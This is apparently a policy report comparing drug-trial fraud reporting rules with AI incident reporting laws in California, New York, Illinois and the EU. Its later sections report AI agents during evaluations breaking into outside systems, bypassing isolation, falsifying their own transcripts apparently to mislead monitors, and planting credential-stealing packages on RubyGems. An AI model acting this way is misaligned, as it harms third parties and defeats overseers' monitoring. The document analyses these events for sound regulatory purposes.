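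The definition does not mention intent, so a sponsor can't avoid reporting by deciding that a doctor was careless rather than dishonest, as Aventis did. But the sponsor must still judge whether the effect on the data is significant, and it has an interest in concluding that it isn't. One misdated form in a trial of 24,000 people clearly falls below the threshold, but it would be hard to say the same of a clinic with a discrepancy in every consent form checked and unexplained similarities in its blood results.

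Article 52 has two gaps for outsourced work. Only the sponsor has to report, so a CRO that conceals its own misconduct from its client doesn't breach the article. Each sponsor also reports only on its own trials. If a laboratory working for 40 companies admitted a fault to one of them, that company would notify the authorities about its trial, and the other 39 would depend on the laboratory or the authorities to tell them.

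The regulation also applies only to trials conducted in the EU. The GVK and Synapse studies took place in India, so Article 52 would not have required anyone to report those breaches even if it had been in force throughout. European regulators had to rely on inspections and on their power over the products sold in Europe.

### The FDA's 45-day proposal

The United States came close to adopting a specific duty to report falsified data. In the 1990s the FDA discovered that one investigator had falsified data in studies supporting 91 applications from 47 sponsors, and tried to find out why nobody had reported it. An internal working group found the existing rules unclear about whose falsification sponsors had to report, how much suspicion was enough to require a report, and how soon they had to make it. Some sponsors had dropped an investigator's data without giving a reason. Others had dismissed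 the investigator without telling the FDA why, leaving that person free to work for someone else.

The FDA proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2010) that would have required sponsors to report information that anyone involved in a study "has, or may have" falsified data. They would have had to report it promptly, and no later than 45 days after becoming aware of it. The duty would have continued after the study ended and after the product reached the market. The agency defined falsification as creating, altering, recording or omitting data so that they do not represent what actually occurred. Its examples included forging a signature on a consent form and attributing a sample to the wrong person, both of which PPD had suspected at the Ketek clinic.

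Sponsors would not have had to establish whether the person had meant to deceive. The FDA set no minimum amount of evidence, because a report that looked trivial to one sponsor might reveal a pattern when the agency combined it with others. The regulator would have to compare these reports itself, rather than rely on the sponsor as it does with adverse events, because the same doctor or laboratory may work for many sponsors.

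The table compares the proposal with the US rule in force and with Article 52. The last row applies each duty to the Aventis case, assuming that the duty was in force at the time and that Aventis became aware on 4 March 2002, the day PPD set out its concerns.

| | US rule in force | FDA's 2010 proposal | EU Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The sponsor ends an investigator's participation | Information that someone has or may have falsified data | A breach likely to have a significant effect on participants or on the reliability of data |
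| Honest mistakes | Reportable only if the investigator has to leave | Excluded | Included if serious enough |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days | 7 days |
| Last day for Aventis to report | None, because it did not dismiss the doctor | 18 April 2002 | 11 March 2002 |

Either of the stricter rules would have required a report more than three months before Aventis submitted the study.

The proposal excluded honest errors, such as transposed digits. The FDA argued that its inspections and the sponsor's monitoring were more likely to catch these, that people who falsify data often do it again elsewhere, and that reports of every mistake could overwhelm the agency. Those arguments make sense for drug trials, where decades of inspection have made ordinary errors fairly easy to find, but they would be weaker for AI testing. The known defects in the 2026 tests, such as the open internet connections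 and AISI's misconfigured prompt, were mistakes rather than fraud, and no inspector was going to find them.

Only sponsors would have had to report, although the FDA encouraged others to. A CRO in PPD's position would still have met its legal duty by telling its client.

### Why the proposal failed

Drug companies and their trade associations objected mainly to the rule's breadth. BIO, the trade body for biotechnology companies, supported the aim but called the rule broad and vague, and criticised it for setting no threshold for reporting a suspicion. According to FDAnews' *Drugmakers Ask FDA to Draw Line Between Fraud, Error in Regulation*, companies wanted a clearer distinction between human error and intentional falsification. Pink Sheet's *US industry concerned about FDA's data falsification rule* also reported that a sponsor could face fines and imprisonment for missing the 45-day limit.

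The complaint about the threshold is partly justified. When a monitor first sees an odd date on a form, it may be a simple mistake or the first sign of an invented patient. A sponsor threatened with prosecution would probably report both, and the FDA already received far more safety reports than it found useful. A report can also damage the reputation of a doctor who turns out to be innocent. The FDA had already said that it would not treat a report as a finding of guilt, and that anyone under suspicion would keep the usual legal protections.

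But requiring clear evidence of intent would have repeated the problem in the Ketek case, where Aventis kept looking for proof and reported nothing. A workable threshold could instead depend on what the sponsor had done about its suspicion. Once a company has called a meeting about possible misconduct or ordered a special analysis of a site's data, as Aventis did in March 2002, it can hardly argue that the matter was too trivial to report. The 45 days would also have given sponsors time to rule out simple mistakes before reporting.

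The FDA left the proposal unfinished for eight years, then withdrew it in September 2018. The withdrawal notice, *Use of Materials Derived from Cattle in Medical Products* (2018), also dropped an unrelated rule on cattle products. The FDA's first reason was that sponsors already had to report when they ended an investigator's participation, and ethics committees when they suspended or terminated their approval of a study. Its second was that it had reviewed recent data and concluded that it was receiving adequate notice of falsification.

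In Retraction Watch's *As China cracks down on faked drug trial data* (2018), Charles Seife, a journalism professor who has studied how the FDA handles research misconduct, disputed the first reason, pointing out that falsification doesn't necessarily lead to either event. The Ketek case supports him, since Aventis did not dismiss the doctor and Copernicus did not withdraw its approval. The existing rules also work badly for a laboratory like Cetero's, whose technicians were not investigators a sponsor could remove from a trial.

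The second reason is harder to assess because the notice did not include the data. A count of the reports the FDA received would show that some sponsors were reporting, but not how many others knew of fraud and did not report it. To estimate that, the agency would have needed to check how often sponsors had already known about fraud that it discovered by other means, such as inspections.

Such a case arose within a year. In August 2019 the FDA announced that someone had manipulated data from animal tests of Zolgensma, a gene therapy made by AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis. AveXis had known of the problem as early as 14 March but did not tell the agency until 28 June, after the treatment's approval on 24 May. Mondaq's *Aaron Josephson weighs in on debate over FDA data falsification rule* describes how the episode revived the argument over the abandoned proposal. Pink Sheet reported that Democratic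 senators questioned the withdrawal.

Under the 2010 proposal, AveXis would have had to report by 28 April, nearly four weeks before the approval. The FDA said the treatment should stay on the market because the manipulated data were a small part of the evidence, so an earlier report might not have changed its decision. But it would have let the agency make that judgement before approving the product. Novartis said it had wanted to complete its own investigation first, but the proposal had told sponsors not to wait for that.

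## Telling the public, and protecting those who report

AveXis told the FDA about its manipulated data on 28 June 2019, but the public did not learn of it until the agency announced it in August. In the meantime, doctors and parents were choosing a gene therapy without knowing about the manipulation. When a company reports a problem only to a regulator, patients, doctors and other researchers cannot act on it until somebody tells them too.

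Regulators have good reasons not to publish every report they receive. An early suspicion may be wrong, and a company that expected its reports to become public might send fewer of them. The FDA doesn't normally even confirm that a company has applied to test a drug unless that is already public. But these reasons apply mostly to unconfirmed reports, and in the United States much stays unpublished even after the FDA has confirmed a problem.

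| Fact about a US drug trial | Who has to publish it |
|---|---|
| The trial exists | The trial's "responsible party", within 21 days of enrolling the first participant |
| Summary results, including totals of adverse events | The responsible party, normally within a year of the trial's completion |
| A single safety report sent to the FDA | Nobody |
| Serious violations found by FDA inspectors | Nobody has to tell readers of the trial's results, though the FDA releases some documents with details removed |
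| Which drugs relied on a discredited laboratory | Nobody, and the FDA treats the names as confidential |

### One responsible party for each trial

ClinicalTrials.gov is the US government's public register of trials. The regulation behind it, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (42 CFR Part 11; eCFR, 2016), gives each trial exactly one responsible party, which must register the trial and submit its results. The responsible party is the sponsor unless the sponsor designates the principal investigator, the doctor who leads the trial. According to the definition reproduced by Michigan State University, the sponsor may do so only if that doctor conducts the trial, controls the data, has the right to publish the results and can meet the regulation's other requirements.

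A CRO cannot be the responsible party for its client. It may prepare and upload the figures, but the sponsor remains responsible for them. This is stricter than the American rule on safety reporting, which lets a sponsor transfer its duties to a CRO in writing. A sponsor may designate an investigator as the responsible party, but not one whose contract forbids publication. In the blood-pressure trial, a doctor at one of the 30 hospitals would have only that hospital's data, so the company would remain the responsible party.

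The results must include the main outcomes and a table of adverse events in each group. A sponsor still seeking approval for its product can delay publishing them for up to two more years. A reader of the register could learn from these results how many patients had liver failure, but not whether the CRO had warned the other hospitals in time.

The duty to submit results does not cover Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that usually include a drug's first use in humans. It would not have applied to the trials of TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474, which were among the most alarming of recent decades, even if they had taken place in the United States.

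Many responsible parties do not comply. In a 2026 press release, the FDA reported that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to be covered by the duty had no results on the register after the deadline. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, though some may have submitted results that had not yet passed the register's quality checks.

The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, so a year's delay could cost $3.65 million. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes enforcement as sporadic, with the first public notice of noncompliance issued only in 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October 2026. Naming one responsible party shows the FDA whom to pursue, but a company with disappointing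 results may reasonably expect the agency not to act.

Europe has a similar problem. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that 48% of trial results there were posted within the legal deadline. The European figure counts late results as failures, while the American one counts only results that are missing altogether, so the comparison doesn't show that European sponsors are worse.

### Violations that journal articles left out

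Doctors are more likely to learn about a trial from a medical journal than from a register. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) examined whether journal articles mention serious problems that FDA inspectors found at trial sites.

The FDA rarely gives an inspection its worst grade, "official action indicated". In the 2013 fiscal year, about 2% of its 644 inspections at trial sites received it. Seife and his journalism students collected documents on 421 inspections with this grade, dating from 1998 to 2013. They used freedom-of-information requests, searches of the FDA's website, and the agency's warning letters and disqualification notices. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that the team could identify only 101. Seife explains in Slate (2015) that they worked out some of the hidden names by comparing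 the documents with trial databases.

Of the 101 trials, 68 had published results, and the team could link specific violations to 57 of these. Inspectors had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the 57, problems with reporting adverse events in 14, and breaking the protocol in 42. Seife and a second reader checked the 78 articles about the 57 trials and found that only three mentioned the violations. The team found no later corrections or retractions that mentioned them.

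Lack of time doesn't explain the omissions, since 59 of the articles appeared at least six months after the inspection. Inspectors usually give the researcher at the site a list of problems within a day. But in a trial with many sites, that researcher may not be one of the article's authors, who might not know about the list unless the researcher or the sponsor tells them.

One researcher falsified a patient's laboratory results to hide poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose of chemotherapy killed the patient. The researcher was sentenced to 71 months in prison for fraud and criminally negligent homicide. No article about that trial mentioned the falsification or the cause of death. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, eight of the 16 sites that the FDA inspected received the worst grade, and the agency judged the entire study unreliable. The articles about the rivaroxaban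 trial did not mention the FDA's findings either.

A third case shows why disclosing a problem need not mean retracting the article. In a trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, one site in China had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant. When analysts excluded all 24 Chinese sites under suspicion, the reduction was significant again. The drug may well reduce deaths, but readers of articles that used the full data had no way of knowing that some of the data were in doubt.

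Seife's sample was not representative, and he warned against applying his 4% figure to trials in general. Some violations are also too minor for an article to mention, and some authors may have left out the bad data without saying so. But most of his documents came from cases that the FDA considered serious enough for formal action, so triviality is unlikely to explain why 75 of the 78 articles did not mention the violations.

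He proposed that the FDA mark affected trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and that journals require authors to declare adverse inspection findings. Marking trials would work better when authors don't know about the findings or have a reason to hide them, because the FDA already knows which site it inspected. The mark should also state which site and which data are in doubt, or readers might dismiss a large trial because of one bad hospital.

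### The drugs the FDA would not name

When the FDA concluded that it could not rely on Cetero's laboratory in Houston, it named the laboratory but not the drugs tested there. *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a 2013 investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, republished by Scientific American, put the number of drugs at about 100, including 81 generics. The FDA could not easily find them because most applications were on paper.

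The agency withheld the names on the legal ground that they were confidential commercial information. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, added that the risk to patients was low and that publishing the names could lead to "misunderstanding and inappropriate actions". A patient who stopped taking a seizure medicine after reading that its test was suspect could be harmed more than one who kept taking it. Woodcock also said the FDA would have disclosed more if it had believed public health was in danger.

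By then, the FDA had received new evidence for 53 drugs and had found no problem in the 21 it had finished reviewing. That supports Woodcock's view of the risk, but 32 reviews were unfinished and the agency would not release its risk assessment. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, accepted that the agency might be right but called the process "a black box" without published reviews. The commercial reason is weaker. The Houston laboratory had closed by 2013, so it is hard to see what trade secret a competitor could learn from a list of its past work, although a competitor could use the list in advertising.

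The European Medicines Agency published its reasoning on all the Cetero-tested medicines it reviewed, and it withdrew seven of them from the market. Woodcock objected that the European agency had fewer drugs to deal with. But the European and American agencies also differed in how they handled a product they both kept on sale, the injectable form of Temodar, a brain cancer drug. The European agency explained which other evidence supported it, while the American label continued to show figures from the Cetero study.

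The secrecy also kept the news from people who had worked on the studies. Max Schwarz, an oncologist in Melbourne who had sent his patients' blood to Houston, learned of the FDA's doubts from a reporter. So did an editor of the journal that had published the Temodar comparison. ProPublica identified five affected drugs by comparing American and European records. Its *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know Relied on Tainted* later added a sixth and reported that the FDA had approved it after citing the laboratory for falsifying data.

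The FDA now releases somewhat more information. In 2024, when it changed the ratings of the generics tested by Synapse Labs, it again withheld the list of drugs as commercially confidential, according to MedShadow, a health news site. In a later case involving Raptim, another contract laboratory, the FDA told patients how to look up a drug's rating, which is "BX" for the affected generics. But many drugs have that rating for unrelated reasons, so a patient who finds it still can't tell whether Raptim tested the drug.

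### What a contractor may say

A contractor that sees misconduct often knows more about it than the regulator does, but its contract may forbid it to disclose what it knows. Contracts between sponsors and CROs usually treat the protocol, the data and the sponsor's communications as confidential, and let the CRO use them only for the agreed work. They typically make an exception for disclosures required by law.

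That exception applies only when someone has a legal duty to report. A CRO that has taken on a sponsor's safety reporting must send the FDA its reports of unexpected reactions and show inspectors its records, so a confidentiality clause doesn't prevent it from doing either. But no clear rule required PPD to tell the FDA about the suspected fraud in the Ketek study, so a voluntary report would have fallen outside the usual exception. A court might have refused to punish PPD for reporting a fraud, but PPD would have had to report before finding out. A legal duty to report would therefore protect contractors that want to report, in addition to compelling those that are reluctant.

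Individual employees have more protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals, including contractors and consultants, immunity from trade-secret claims if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers giving the FDA documents to report that a laboratory is inventing results, but not giving them to a newspaper.

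The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further. It covers reports of breaches of the clinical trials regulation and protects people who work for a sponsor's contractors and subcontractors. Employers cannot use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights. The directive also protects people who go public, but generally only if an authority has failed to act on an earlier report, the danger is imminent, or reporting to the authority would be risky or pointless.

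A sponsor's contract may limit when investigators can publish or discuss a trial's results. The responsible party has to declare on ClinicalTrials.gov whether such an agreement exists, unless the investigator is the sponsor's employee. Readers can then see that the doctors who ran the trial may not be free to criticise it, but the doctors are still bound by the agreement.

### Brook Jackson and the Pfizer vaccine trial

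Regulators often depend on one employee to tell them what a contractor is doing. Cashton Briscoe, the employee whose complaint led Cetero to investigate its Houston laboratory, also called the FDA in June 2009. He then changed his mind and missed a meeting with an inspector. His call still made the inspector reconsider the laboratory's unusually clean records. Two days after the missed meeting, Cetero itself told the FDA about the allegations.

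Brook Jackson went further and lost her job. Pfizer, the sponsor of a large trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, had hired the CRO Icon to manage the trial, and another contractor, Ventavia, ran three of the trial's sites. Judge Willett (2026) describes what happened next in a ruling for the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Ventavia hired Jackson in September 2020 as a regional director whose responsibilities included training and quality assurance. In her roughly two weeks there, she repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were departing from the protocol and breaking regulations, and she recommended pausing enrolment. She then reported her concerns to the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit", and resumed enrolment the next day.

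The public learned of the complaint more than a year later, in November 2021, when the journalist Paul Thacker reported in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, that Jackson had supplied internal documents, photographs and recordings. She alleged that Ventavia had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up adverse events, and that some staff could have learned who had received the vaccine. Former colleagues supported parts of her account. An FDA inspector had telephoned her after she complained, but she heard nothing more. Ventavia's sites were not among the nine that the FDA listed as inspected when it approved the vaccine.

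Pfizer replied that it had investigated a complaint about the sites in 2020, corrected problems where necessary and found nothing that would invalidate the trial. The FDA said it had full confidence in the data behind its decisions. Both could be right about the vaccine even if Jackson's allegations about Ventavia were true, because the three sites enrolled only about 1,000 of roughly 44,000 participants. The main result was based on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. If cases were spread evenly, about four came from Ventavia's sites, and removing them would hardly change the result.

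But that calculation does not show whether the participants at those sites were safe or whether the FDA should have inspected the sites. Pfizer's briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers in December 2020 did not mention problems at Ventavia. The company may have considered the problems resolved, but the advisers could not judge whether they were. Pfizer could have disclosed the complaint and still defended its data by adding a sentence that named the sites and gave the results without their data.

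### Why the law did not protect her

Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon in January 2021 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. She argued that the government had bought vaccines on the strength of unreliable data. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas dismissed the case in March 2023 in its *Order and Opinion Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), but later allowed her to file a revised complaint. The government then stepped in to end the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents.

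On 13 November 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal in full. Jackson cannot bring the fraud claims again, although the government could. Willett explains that the claims belong to the government even when a private person brings them. This arrangement makes sense when the government is a victim deciding whether a lawsuit is worth its cost. In this case the government had also authorised and promoted the vaccine, so it had its own reasons to avoid a long public examination of the clinical trial. No court held a trial on Jackson's allegations, so the ruling does not establish whether they were true.

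Jackson also claimed that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation. Under the False Claims Act, an employee must show that she was trying to stop fraud against the government, that her employer knew this, and that it punished her for it. In *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld*, the law professor Reiss (2026) reports that the court found Jackson had shown neither of the first two. She had complained about breaches of trial rules, which are not necessarily fraud against the government. The lower court had also declined to rule on a separate state-law claim.

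An employee who sees unsafe practices will naturally describe them as unsafe, and may know nothing about what the sponsor has told the government or what the government has paid for. To be sure of protection under this law, she would have to accuse her employer of fraud before she had evidence of it. She would also have to show that her employer knew of her report, which she may be unable to do if she contacted the FDA confidentially.

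Ventavia also has a fair point, since companies do dismiss new employees who are unsuited to the job. A rule that made every dismissal after a complaint unlawful would let a failing employee protect her job by complaining. The European directive deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Ventavia could still have won under this rule with evidence of poor performance, but Jackson would not have had to prove what her managers knew on the day they dismissed her.

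Neither approach does much to protect a contractor as a company. An employee who loses her job for reporting misconduct may be able to sue, but a CRO that reports its client to a regulator may not get the next contract, and the client doesn't have to give a reason.

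## What AI law requires developers and evaluators to report

The laws on AI incidents require developers to report, but an evaluator has no legal duty to do so, unlike a CRO that has taken on a sponsor's safety reporting. Two such laws were in force in the summer of 2026, one in California and one in the European Union, and neither clearly required anyone to report the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

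### The laws and their deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

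New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes it as harmonising directly with California's rules, but its reporting deadline is shorter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Dunne (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that they share their scope, definitions and core obligations, and that Illinois adds an independent audit of developers' safety practices. Those audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

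Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the EU's Code of Practice does. Developers can sign this voluntary code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

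| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | State officials | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
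| By when | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or health is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay. Under the Code: 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July. If the incidents had been reportable and each reporting period had started that day, its report would have been due on 27 July under New York's deadline, 29 July under the Code and 8 August under California's. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

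The Code also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend that report but doesn't have to.

California's SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, so a developer would have to report one that happened on an evaluator's machines after discovering it. But the law doesn't require the evaluator to tell the developer, and it doesn't define "discovering". If Irregular had waited a month before telling OpenAI about its model, a Californian deadline would have fallen a month later.

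### Why SB 53 did not cover the hacks

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
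- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The listed causes include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The break-ins of 2026 were this type of event but fell far below the thresholds, and none is known to have injured anyone.

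The deception category comes closest but doesn't fit the Irregular incidents, in which the models attacked outsiders and are not known to have deceived their developers. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent used fake identities against the maintainer of a software project rather than the agent's developer.

The Hugging Face case is harder. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), mentions that some of OpenAI's agents successfully falsified their own transcripts. If they did so to mislead OpenAI's monitors, most of the definition is met, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deceit. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and LawAI doubts any developer can judge that with confidence. Pho's *California’s first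 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California's officials decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the law. One amendment to the bill, listed in a California Assembly analysis, limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". One advantage of this limit is that a developer can usually tell whether someone has been injured. Another is that the state avoids the large number of uninformative reports that the FDA received from drug sponsors.

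But the threshold is far higher than drug law's, under which one patient's unexpected hospital stay can require a report if evidence suggests the drug caused it. The threshold also conflicts with SB 53's purpose, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law's first year, describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. A break-in that injures nobody provides useful evidence while there is still time to act on it.

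The computing threshold causes a separate problem, because outsiders often can't tell which models exceed it. Public data don't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach exceeded it. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. If another developer's model attacked a company's systems, the company might not know whether SB 53 applied.

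Even a reportable incident might not have led to a warning for Irregular's other clients, who needed one in July. The state can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI points out that it cannot pass them to other developers exposed to the same failure.

### What OpenAI, Wiener and others want changed

A month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

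Monitoring would address the longest delay in the Irregular cases, the months before anyone noticed. Monitoring alone would not produce more reports to the state, because most of the incidents it uncovered would still fall outside the definition. The amendment would also have to specify who monitors tests run on an evaluator's machines.

One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI described its new safeguards as costly, which is a reason to consider how smaller developers would pay for monitoring. Undetected break-ins are still a problem, whatever OpenAI's motive.

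State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises that bill's main requirements as safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. SB 1047 would also have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including those in which a model acted autonomously in ways its user had not requested. The Hugging Face breach might have qualified even if it injured no one, but OpenAI would still have had to judge how much the breach had increased the risk.

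LawAI proposes a test that requires less judgement. Developers would report certain observable events, including a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not they caused harm. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. The state could send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them.

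This definition would have covered the break-ins at Irregular. It could also cover trivial events, such as a model circumventing a control for two seconds on an isolated machine. The state would need a simple form for minor cases, or it would have the FDA's problem of too many reports.

California's government has also moved toward broader reporting. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which led to recommendations two months later. They include expanded incident reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

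On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and promised an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, also quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who wants to put "full incident reporting" into law. Until the legislature passes such a bill, the 2025 definition remains in force.

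### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU definition, in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, has a much lower threshold for physical harm. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
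- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death qualifies, but a computer intrusion does not clearly fit any of these categories. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch write in LawAI's analysis of the Act that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. California's law expressly includes intangible property but requires a billion dollars of damage. The records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted might therefore not count as property under the EU's definition, and in California they would count but be worth far too little to meet the threshold.

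The definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models poorly because the EU first drafted the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap by treating "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents in its guidelines. The Code of Practice has a similar provision. Both give the examples of cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, including by the model itself.

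A developer could argue that this refers to attacks on a model, not attacks by one. Bastians and Herbosch reply that a model copying its own weights is already acting as the attacker, and that the Code lists hacking by models among the risks developers must address. Their reading of the guidelines is more convincing, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, so a judge could still hold that the Commission cannot add to a list that lawmakers wrote into the Act.

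It is also unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined the attack after bypassing the measures that isolated them from the internet and each other. The Irregular incidents were smaller and varied widely. Mythos 5's intrusion into a security company seems serious by any ordinary standard. Gemini reportedly retrieved nothing, so Google would have a better argument that it owed no report.

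### The missing report on RubyGems

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it did not formally report an earlier incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, the public registry for software written in the Ruby language. According to LawAI, OpenAI's agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

Independent security researchers made this public in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

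There was probably no serious breach to report if OpenAI's description is right. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, which may not count because it was unsuccessful. The Act refers to incidents that "lead to" harm, and the Commission's guidelines do not make clear whether this includes near misses.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty narrowly. It cites a further incident that OpenAI did not report, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. These cases fit a narrow interpretation, but OpenAI may instead have judged each one minor.

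In the Ketek fraud, Aventis could not prove that its investigator had invented data, and treated that as a reason not to tell the FDA. After an incident, an AI developer likewise investigates its own model and decides whether the result is serious enough to report. A duty modelled on the FDA's abandoned 2010 proposal on falsified data, applying whenever a model "may have" attacked someone, would have required OpenAI to report the allegation in the RubyGems case and give its reasons for doubting it.

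### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Developers have another possible defence in the EU. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it is "placed on the market or put into service". The break-ins happened during tests, many of them on unreleased models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer would not have to report to the AI Office what an unreleased model did in a test, though other EU laws would still apply.

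The opposing reading is based on Article 55, which requires providers to test their models by attacking them and to assess risks that arise during development. It would be strange for the Act to require a dangerous test but not cover the damage it caused. Some legal scholars conclude that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement must wait until its release.

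Bastians and Herbosch also rely on the words "directly or indirectly". One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly released on 9 July, during the incident. They argue that its involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the part played by an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits awkwardly with an accidental escape from a simulation, even if the model breaks into a real company.

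The case for the exemption is strongest for a model that was never meant for sale and weakest for one already available to customers. This gives odd results, because the owner of a hacked website suffers the same damage whatever the developer's commercial plans. In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic's internal research model scanned more targets than any other model is known to have scanned, yet it would be among the easiest to exempt.

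The Commission has not accepted that testing falls outside its powers. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced that the AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of the inquiry. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

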